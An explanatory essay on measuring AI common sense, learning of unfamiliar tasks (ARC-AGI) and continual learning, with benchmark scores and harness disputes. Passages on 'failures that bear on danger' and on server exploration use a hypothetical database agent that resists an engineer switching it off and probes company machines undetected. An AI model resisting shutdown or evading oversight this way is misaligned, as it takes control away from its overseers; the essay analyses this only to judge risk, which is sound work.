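Even as a routine check, HellaSwag has serious faults. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to inspect all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators. In 85.1 per cent of the questions, at least one false ending was absurd in itself. One ending recommended car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Chizhov and colleagues then removed the beginnings of the passages and tested ten small and medium-sized models again. On average, 68 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same. Many of these unchanged choices were wrong, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

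WinoGrande did better in this check. Without the question text, the model Chizhov and colleagues used fell to 49.8 per cent, about chance. The model therefore needs information from the sentences to answer correctly more often than chance, though it could still be using it in a shallow way.

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) tested this by rewording the WinoGrande sentences without changing their meaning. Every model tested scored lower on the reworded sentences. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, fell from 78 to 70 per cent. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the new wording also required a different way of deriving an answer from the model's probabilities. Contamination explained little of the WinoGrande scores, but it is a more plausible worry for the original schemas, 58.2 per cent of which were in one widely used collection of training text.

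In a 2023 survey, Davis counted 139 common-sense benchmarks, 102 of them in text. He found that many contained flawed questions and that large areas of common sense had no benchmark. He argued for spending the effort to get every question right, which is slow work at three questions an hour.

Kocijan and colleagues see a problem beyond the bad questions. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people do. They now call this a mistake, since language models learned to resolve pronouns from vast amounts of text and still showed little evidence of consistent common sense elsewhere. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for solving schemas that did not address the problem of understanding.

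Arguments about risk can go wrong in the same way if they assume that a machine must use common sense to outwit an engineer because a person would. If a machine can do this by other means, a low score on a common-sense test is less reassuring than it looks.

Despite this criticism, some performance should still count as evidence of common sense. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as giving free answers about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Systems in 2026 routinely do both. To reconstruct Umberto Eco's library, Mollick's model had to draw many everyday conclusions about rooms, shelves and books that nobody had turned into multiple-choice questions. A trick for resolving pronouns can't easily explain that. Sceptics can still reasonably ask how often such conclusions are wrong, and in which areas.

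### Why it helps to score whole pairs

The original challenge used only one sentence from each pair. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recommends using both and giving a point only if the system gets both right. When each sentence has two possible answers, this lowers the expected score for guessing from 50 to 25 per cent.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of sentences, and a model can solve 80 of the pairs without guessing. It might guess at random on the other 20, separately for each sentence. On average, it would then get both sentences right in a quarter of those pairs, one right in half and neither right in a quarter. Or it might follow a fixed surface cue, such as choosing the first noun, which gives the same answer to both sentences and is right for exactly one of them.

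| Behaviour on the 20 unknown pairs | Both right | One right | Neither right | Single items correct | Whole pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 85 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 85% |
| Fixed surface cue | 80 | 20 | 0 | 90% | 80% |

In general, if the model knows a share k of the pairs, both kinds of behaviour give the same score on single items:

items correct = k + (1 − k)/2

The scores on whole pairs differ:

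pairs correct with guessing = k + (1 − k)/4

pairs correct with a fixed cue = k

Single-item scores give the same credit for a lucky guess as for following a cue that happens to point to the right answer, so they cannot distinguish the two. Pair scoring gives no credit for following the cue, because a cue that works on one item always fails on its twin. A guesser will still get a few pairs right by chance.

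The example is close to a real case. Elazar and colleagues found that RoBERTa, after training on WinoGrande, got 89.71 per cent of the Winograd sentences right but only 79.41 per cent of the pairs. Those percentages fit a set of 136 pairs in which the model got both sentences right in 108 and exactly one right in each of the other 28. If the model had been guessing, 28 half-right pairs should have come with about 14 completely wrong ones, but on these figures there were none. On the pairs it failed, RoBERTa evidently gave the same answer whichever word was in the sentence.

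With only 136 pairs, the number a model gets completely wrong is a better sign of whether it is guessing than its pair score. Chance alone can easily move the score by three points in either direction, so 85 per cent is hard to distinguish from 80. But a model that guessed on a fifth of the pairs would get about seven completely wrong, and would have less than one chance in 2,000 of avoiding any.

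Pair scoring doesn't detect cues in the changed word itself. A model can get both sentences right by associating "repaired" with the roof and "removed" with the tree. To look for such cues, Elazar and colleagues gave RoBERTa only the part of each sentence that contained the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". That part doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, but RoBERTa was right 64.88 per cent of the time, so some of its success on the full sentences probably came from associations too.

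### Trick questions with everyday answers

As models neared the top scores on older tests, researchers looked for questions that ordinary people found easy and language models still got wrong. The best-known collection is SimpleBench, created in 2024 by a YouTuber known as Philip. One of its published questions gives the number of ice cubes that someone drops into a hot frying pan each minute and asks how many whole cubes are left at the end. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but a careless reader does the arithmetic.

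Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a test of 213 questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. Each question has six options, so guessing would yield about 17 per cent. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. The standard prompt tells models to choose "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint when an unrealistic calculation would lead to the wrong option.

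In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 per cent on SimpleBench, against a human baseline of 83.7. By late 2025, the leaderboard listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4 per cent. Claude Fable reached 81.9 per cent in June 2026, according to Doroshenko, who publishes a newsletter on benchmark results. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5. In about two years, the best score rose from about half the human baseline to slightly above it.

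The last three points should carry little weight, because the human baseline comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, sampling error alone means the true average could be anywhere between about 79 and 89 per cent. The uncertainty is larger if people differ much in how well they spot tricks. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists inconsistent human baselines among the common weaknesses of reasoning benchmarks, along with leaked questions and multiple-choice formats. The safe conclusion is that the best models now do about as well on these questions as the few people who have tried them.

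High scores on SimpleBench weaken the use of trick questions as evidence that language models lack common sense, but they don't prove that the models have it. The questions contain deliberate traps, and a model can learn to look for them. A person who always suspected a trick would also do well on SimpleBench, but the same habit might make them difficult to work with.

### Impossible events on video

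Video tests check whether a system can work out for itself how objects behave, whereas in text somebody has already described the world. They borrow a method from developmental psychology, based on the finding that babies look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains how to adapt the method to a video model, by calculating how badly the model predicts each frame and treating the error as a measure of surprise. A model that has learned how objects behave should have larger errors on a video of an impossible event than on a video of a possible one.

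*IntPhys 2* (2025), by Bordes and colleagues, uses computer-generated scenes to test four principles: objects still exist when out of sight, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and do not pass through each other. People scored close to 100 per cent, while most models scored at chance (50 per cent). The scenes include moving shadows, natural obstructions and sometimes a moving camera, so a model cannot succeed just by learning one simple setting.

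MVP, a video test that Krojer and colleagues released the same year, also uses pair scoring. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that models answer the same question about two very similar videos with opposite correct answers, and must get both right. People scored 92.9 per cent and the best open model scored 40.2 per cent, while guessing would yield 25 per cent.

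These results show that AI systems in 2025 were much better with words than with moving objects. They are too old to show what the best systems of December 2026 can do. A low score can also have causes other than a poor grasp of physics. The surprise method assumes that violations of physics drive the prediction error, but a flickering shadow may produce a larger error than a ball passing through a wall.

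### Building a fresh test

Published questions are unreliable for judging a new model because they may be in its training data. People writing new questions should first decide which domains to cover. Kocijan and colleagues regret that the Winograd collection was built from whatever sentences could be made to work. Only one of its schemas concerned what people know about each other's knowledge, and the collection hardly covered practical crafts. The new questions should not require the system to learn anything, unlike the puzzles that test learning.

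Each question needs a second version with the opposite answer, written in natural language, with answer options that are equally sensible and similar in length. For example, in "Maria didn't tell Ann that the backup had failed because she already knew", "she" is Ann. If "already knew" is changed to "didn't know", "she" is Maria. A few dozen people who have not seen the questions should answer both versions under the same conditions as the model. The test's author should also run the model with the question removed and discard items that it still gets right too often. Finally, the author should reword a sample of the questions to see whether the answers change.

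Distinguishing a model that gets 95 per cent of pairs right from one that gets 90 would take about 400 pairs, which at Davis's pace would take about 130 hours to write. Some questions should ask for a free-form answer with reasons, even though these take longer to mark, because models that chose the right referent in the older tests often could not pick the right explanation. Keeping the questions secret is difficult, because testing a company's model over the Internet means sending them to the company. It is therefore wise to hold some back, as Davis did with 60 schemas that he never published.

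### Failures that bear on danger

A model that overlooks melted ice may still be able to stop an engineer from switching it off. To do this, the database agent in the earlier example needs everyday knowledge of computers and especially of people, but it doesn't need to see or to reason about objects like frying pans. It must know that the engineer can see the error messages, that she will probably phone a colleague if the controls stop responding, and that the colleague does not yet know what she knows. If a model consistently failed at this kind of reasoning, its attempts to resist would be clumsy and people would soon notice. The Winograd collection could hardly have detected such a failure, because only one of its schemas is about what people know of each other's knowledge.

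The failure also has to persist when the tester rewords the question or tells the model to think about what each person knows. If it doesn't, the model already had the ability. Clymer and colleagues are stricter and require the model to fail even after training for the task.

How often a model fails matters less than how much each failure sets it back. An agent that misjudges people one time in twenty can often try again, and is barely set back if nobody sees the mistake. The same error rate protects people much better when each mistake alerts an engineer who can act on it.

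## Testing whether a system can learn unfamiliar tasks

A test of general learning, unlike a test of common sense, needs tasks that are unfamiliar to everyone who takes it. Such tasks are hard to find for language models, which have been trained on text about nearly everything. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.) During 2026, the best systems went from failing the third version almost completely to finishing every level, although the result depends heavily on how much information the tester lets them retain.

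### Having a skill and acquiring one

Suppose two hotel employees both use the booking system without mistakes. One has worked with the same software for ten years, and the other first saw it on Monday. They have the same skill, but only the newcomer has given any evidence of learning quickly. Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI researchers had been measuring skill and neglecting how systems acquired it. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat any human at Go, but its victories are very weak evidence of how quickly it would learn to play something else.

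Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given the system's prior knowledge and experience. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is:

learning efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising to a task is harder the less it resembles anything the system has practised. Prior knowledge includes whatever the developers built in, such as a library of useful operations. The full definition averages over many tasks and measures its terms by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so the formula doesn't produce scores, but it shows what a test has to hold constant.

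An ordinary benchmark measures only how well a system performs a task. A developer can raise the score with more training, and the same score would look identical whether the system had learned from ten examples or ten billion. Outsiders can't measure the system's experience either, because they don't know everything in its training data. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing tasks that nobody could have trained for. The only relevant experience then comes from the test itself, which gives every system and every person the same small amount.

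Prior knowledge has to be equal too. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the tests, says in its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the tasks rely only on "core knowledge". Psychologists use this term for basic ideas that people have very early in life, such as that objects persist and that a shape can be symmetrical. The tasks avoid language, so a system gains nothing from having been trained on more text.

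### Puzzles with coloured grids

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. This one is invented and much smaller. R stands for a red cell, G for a grey one and a dot for an empty one.

```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
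before     after       before     after       before
. . . .    . . . .     R . . R    . . . .     . R . .
. R . .    . . . .     . . . .    . . . R     . R . R
. . . .    . . . .     . . . G    . . . G     . . . .
. . . .    . R . .     . . . .    R . . .     G . . G
```

After the first example, the rule might be "move red down two rows" or "move red to the bottom row". The second example rules out both, because one red cell moves down three rows and the other stops above a grey cell. Both examples fit a rule in which red cells fall until something stops them and grey cells stay where they are. In the test grid, the two red cells in the second column should end up in the bottom two rows, and the red cell in the fourth column should stop on top of the grey one. The examples never show red landing on red, so the solver has to extend the idea of falling to a new case.

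For five years language models did very badly at such puzzles. On the first version, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). Specialised programs did better. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a system adjusts its connection strengths to each puzzle before answering.

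Scores jumped that December with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. It can propose a rule, check it against the examples and drop it if it fails. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7 per cent on 100 private puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing.

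Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but used rules that take several steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 for version 1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition solved only 24 per cent, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a year later, in the results of 4 December, four teams passed 85 per cent and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent.

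### Games without instructions

The first two versions give the solver all the information it needs. In version 3, released in March 2026, the solver has to find that information by playing. Each task is a small computer game on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five action keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win.

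*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a game called FT09, in which small patterned tiles specify which of the tiles around them must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The rule is simple, but the player has to discover it. ARC Prize divides this work into four components. In FT09, exploration would mean clicking on tiles to see what happens, and modelling would mean working out from the results how clicks affect colours. Goal-setting would mean realising that the patterns describe a finished state to aim for. Planning would mean choosing clicks that produce that state, and changing the plan when a click has an unexpected effect.

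To keep the games unfamiliar, the designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of everyday things and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and serve as a demonstration. The other 110 are hidden, harder and mostly built on different mechanics.

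More than 450 members of the public tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Generally, about ten people played each game, with one attempt each. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. But the figures for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to only 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished the hardest.

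### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs, compared with people who were also playing for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

The baseline is the upper median of the people who completed the level, which is the third-best player if four or five completed it. Suppose the baseline for the third level of a six-level game is 18 actions and an AI system takes 24:

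level score = (18 / 24)² = 0.5625, or about 56 per cent

The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. In this six-level game, the third level has a weight of 3 out of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, so its score of 0.5625 adds 0.5625 × 3/21, or about 8 percentage points, to the game score. A system that completes only the first five levels can score at most 15/21, or 71 per cent. The overall score is the average over all games.

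Squaring heavily penalises trial and error. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Official runs stop at five times the baseline, when completing a level would earn 4 per cent of the credit.

Only actions in the game count, so a system can think for any length of time between them. The score therefore measures how much a system learns from each observation, and doesn't measure time or money. Until April, the baseline was the second-best player on each level, a stricter standard than the median that replaced it. ARC Prize estimated that this change, along with a slightly higher cap on level scores, raised results by about half a percentage point. But AI systems were completing hardly any levels at that time, and a system that completes most of them could gain much more from an easier baseline.

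### From half a per cent to 100

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.5 per cent on the hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2 per cent.

On 3 September ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play.

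The results of 4 December, as Faisal reports them, have the same split:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score given |

Astra's run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, or about $340 a game if that covers playing each of the set's 55 games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $20 a game. They received about $130 for a session, in which they typically tried nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished. With the standard harness, Astra cost less at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one because it needed fewer actions to finish. The maximum setting cost $26,000 and scored 62.7 per cent, while the medium setting cost $48,000 and scored 38.6 per cent.

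### Systems that ran offline on modest hardware

Competition entries have to run without an Internet connection on hardware that the organisers provide, so they can't use a company's largest models. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives a computing limit of $50 for 120 grid puzzles. Chen scored 91.25 per cent on version 2 with a system of this kind. Tufa Labs won on version 3 with 72.56 per cent. A year earlier, it had won a preview competition with only three hidden games, scoring 12.58 per cent.

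*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry. It runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit on a single professional graphics card. In each game, an agent tests a guess about the rules by trying a few actions at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that it consults later. The neural network doesn't change during play, so all the learning takes place in these files and in the text the model can see. On the leaderboards visible to competitors during the contest, the system scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, after nine hours of computing, and 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

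These entries make it hard to argue that learning an unfamiliar game requires an enormous data centre, at least once somebody has trained the underlying model. They are weaker evidence of *general* learning, because people built them for this one contest, and in Chollet's formula the builders' ingenuity counts as prior knowledge. A very simple program that is clearly not a general learner can also solve some of the grid puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one without any neural network that solves 13 per cent of the public test puzzles of version 2, for less than a hundredth of a cent each.

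### The dispute over memory

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 in July, since it had helped settle open problems in mathematics and had completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blame the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each action. The harness also discarded the oldest part of a game's record when the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

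Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that it trains the model this way and customers use it this way, so the official harness tested the model in a setup that nobody uses. The public games are easier, so Sol's 38.3 per cent and Opus 5's 30.2 don't show which model is better, although some reports compared Sol's score favourably with Opus 5's.

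At the launch, ARC Prize had explained that it uses a minimal harness because it wants to measure a model's general intelligence, and a harness can contain a great deal of human intelligence. To show this, it released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying recorded human solutions. It got better evidence from an experiment in which outside researchers developed harnesses with access to only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, it scored 0 with and without the harness. BP35's difficulty doesn't explain the score of zero, because although few people finish the game, each of the ten most successful players completed at least six of its nine levels.

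The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all customers and "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3". He thought it might be unfair for each company to use different settings, but tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now provides for both test conditions, which it calls "Standard" and "Provider Adapter".

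What remains objectionable on Chollet's terms is a harness made for the test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, present one called Schema. It makes the model write each game's mechanism as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan inside the program before acting. The same model then gets three very different scores on the same public games:

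| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness in July | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, history summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema's figure is somewhat inflated, because when Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game at a higher setting and kept the better result.

The headline of Constantin's (2026) article on The Next Web, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, supports the sceptics. This seems wrong for Astra's 99.9 per cent. The harness contains no information about the games and can't play them. It only lets the model keep its own thoughts, which the human testers were also free to do. The higher score is the fairer measure of whether AI can learn an unfamiliar task within a session. The standard score is useful for comparing models from different companies, and it also measures how well a model selects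 what to write down when it will lose everything else.

Even a harness made for the test is relevant to judging danger. When Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July, a better arrangement of the same model was already playing the public games well, so the score was very misleading evidence of whether it could learn unfamiliar games. This clearly illustrates the warning from Clymer and colleagues that testers are unlikely to find the best harness for a task.

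### Practice on similar puzzles

The more serious objection to high scores is that developers may have trained their models on similar material. They very probably did for the grid puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the colours as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or explaining which number meant which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. Chollet also said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles of version 1.

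A company can go much further by having a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms as correct, and train on the reasoning that produced them. After millions of rounds, few puzzles in the hidden set will be very different from everything the model has practised. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, intentionally or not. If so, the models would really be solving the puzzles, but their scores would be much weaker evidence that they can learn unfamiliar tasks.

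Version 3 is better protected because the hidden games differ so much from the public ones. A company could still generate thousands of games without instructions and train a model to work out their rules. Published information about Astra doesn't show whether OpenAI did this. The jump from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in under two months could reflect a more capable model or a lot of relevant practice. The games used for testing companies' models could also leak. A leak is unlikely to explain the 72.56 per cent score in the competition, which uses a separate set of 55 games that ARC Prize shares with only a few partners.

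How much practice matters depends on what it taught the model. A system that has only memorised common mechanics from invented games will fail on a different kind of problem. But practice can also teach a system to try things, write down what it learns and test its guesses, which is useful in many places besides games. Testing the system on unfamiliar tasks of another kind, such as operating an undocumented machine or using software that appeared after its training, would show what it learned. OpenAI's example is that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ends. This gives OpenAI's case some support, though a sequel isn't entirely unfamiliar to a model trained on text about the original.

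Whether the results support Russell's complaint about how many examples AI needs also depends on which experience is counted. Astra learns in fewer moves than most of the people who tried the games, but it is still far less efficient than a person if everything it read and practised beforehand is included, as Chollet's definition requires. Including that earlier experience is reasonable for judging how intelligent the system is, but what it could soon do in an unfamiliar setting depends only on how much additional experience it needs.

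The database agent from the earlier example would be in such a setting if it had to find its way around the company's other machines before the engineer could stop it. Every probe of an unfamiliar server may set off an alarm, so an agent that learns a lot from a few actions is harder to catch than one that tries everything. In this respect, the figure of 96 per cent of levels is more worrying than the 99.9 per cent score. But nothing in an ARC-AGI game happens until the player acts, and the player can restart the level after a mistake. The engineer can act at any time, and she may change the passwords while the agent is still working out what they open.

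### What version 4 is meant to test

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets an "invention gap", with tasks that can't be solved without new ideas. Case and Danger call its subject "open-ended innovation". In ARC-AGI-3, the designers have already set every rule and winning position, and the player only has to find them.

It is less clear that such a gap exists than it was in March, when ARC Prize wrote that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation were still well out of reach. ARC Prize has since cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It thinks AI can now work exhaustively through open problems, but only after people have formalised them. Someone who expects short timelines could answer that a proof which eluded mathematicians for more than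 160 years must have contained at least one new idea.

Version 4 cannot measure invention until its designers define what counts as one, and they may not have long to do so. Language models took about five years to do well on version 1, but Astra reached 99.9 per cent on version 3 a little over five months after the test launched.

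## Testing whether what a system learns lasts

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures what a model learns during one game, but not whether it could use any of that a week later. Employers expect someone who learned the booking system in March to still know it in June, and to have picked up the regular guests' habits by then. *Lasting learning*, which researchers call *continual learning*, means keeping lessons after the session ends and building on them.

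### Context, notes and weights

A deployed system has three places to keep a lesson. The first is its *context*, the text the model is currently reading, which includes its instructions, the conversation and the results of its actions. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a context of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to a 300-page book. A model can use a correction in its context at once, but a long context makes every further step more expensive. When the context is full, the harness must cut or summarise something, and when the session ends, the rest disappears too.

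Notes and other files survive the session. They cost almost nothing to store and can grow without limit, and people can read them. But they contain only what the model could put into words, and they help only if it later finds the right note and the note is still true. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host Dwarkesh Patel describes how Claude Code would undo an improvement that had taken him and the program a lot of work, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

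The *weights* are the connection strengths that developers set in training. They hold everything the model learned in training, including skills that nobody could write down, and the model can use it without looking anything up. Changing the weights takes a training run, and a day's work yields little suitable data. Running a separate set of weights for each customer is also expensive. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when it writes more than 2,400 texts at once with the same weights. Serving a single user with personal weights might take over 100 times as much computing for the same work.

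*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a benchmark, puts all this into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system keeps outside them, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes. When an agent such as Codex learns by keeping notes, s changes and θ stays the same.

### How new training damages old skills

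One reason companies don't simply update the weights every evening is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material damages old skills. Researchers described it in 1989. A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose both weights are 1. The inputs (1, 1) then produce 2, which is the right answer for an old task. In a new task, the inputs (1, 0) should produce 3. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because its input is 0. The network now gets the new task right, but the inputs (1, 1) produce 4. The network could have done both tasks with weights of 3 and −1, but training on the new example alone could not change w₂.

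Mixing the old example back into the training, a remedy called *replay*, would lead to those weights. Another remedy, *regularisation*, penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier state. Both help, but replay needs old data or a substitute, and too strong a penalty prevents the model from learning.

How much language models forget varies widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies in which further training lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 2 to 10 per cent. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found substantial forgetting even when the trainable weights made up less than 1 per cent of the model, though a well-chosen penalty greatly reduced it without hindering the new task.

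How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. For *RL's Razor* (2025), researchers trained dozens of models on the same prompts and then retested their old skills. Some models learned by imitating worked examples. Others learned by reinforcement, meaning that they produced their own answers and training strengthened the good ones. The models that learned new skills by imitation forgot a substantial amount, and those that learned by reinforcement forgot much less. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same in two families of models and traced the difference to training on the model's own answers. In the small model that *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines, reinforcement preserved more of the internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

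Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His view is unsurprising, since he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, but the results on reinforcement suggest that forgetting is a matter of degree.

Forgetting may also be partly an illusion. One study listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* found that further training changes which task a model takes a prompt to be, without erasing the ability itself. Anyone claiming that a model has lost a dangerous skill should therefore try other prompts first.

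### Patel's argument and the replies

Patel's 2025 essay made lasting learning a central topic in the debate about AI timelines. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten. His human editors had started with less general knowledge but improved by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked. A model could pick up some of this within a session but lost it when the session ended.

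Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a line of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will ever play well, however good the notes become. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as well as a human can. After that he expected very rapid change, because copies of one model could pool what they had each learned in different jobs.

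Patel (2025) also pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that this would be a waste of money if a human-like learner were close, because the model could learn Excel on the job.

Some critics thought better notes would be enough. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and expected progress from giving models better access to a user's information. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. The saxophone comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model that reads the notes isn't a beginner and can save a working program instead of advice. Patel himself made an exception for software engineering, where so much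 of the work is text. The comparison works better for an editor's taste, which is hard to write down.

Others thought retraining could simply become more frequent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that companies might add a training run every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. He gave flexible learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people probably learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement. He said AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each example, but he saw both as differences of degree.

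Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning that year, but he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that reaching the human level of it might take another five to ten years. By Patel's own account, his forecast was closer than Douglas's. In August 2026 he still thought that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people if it had to rely on files to carry information from one session to the next. In November he said in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

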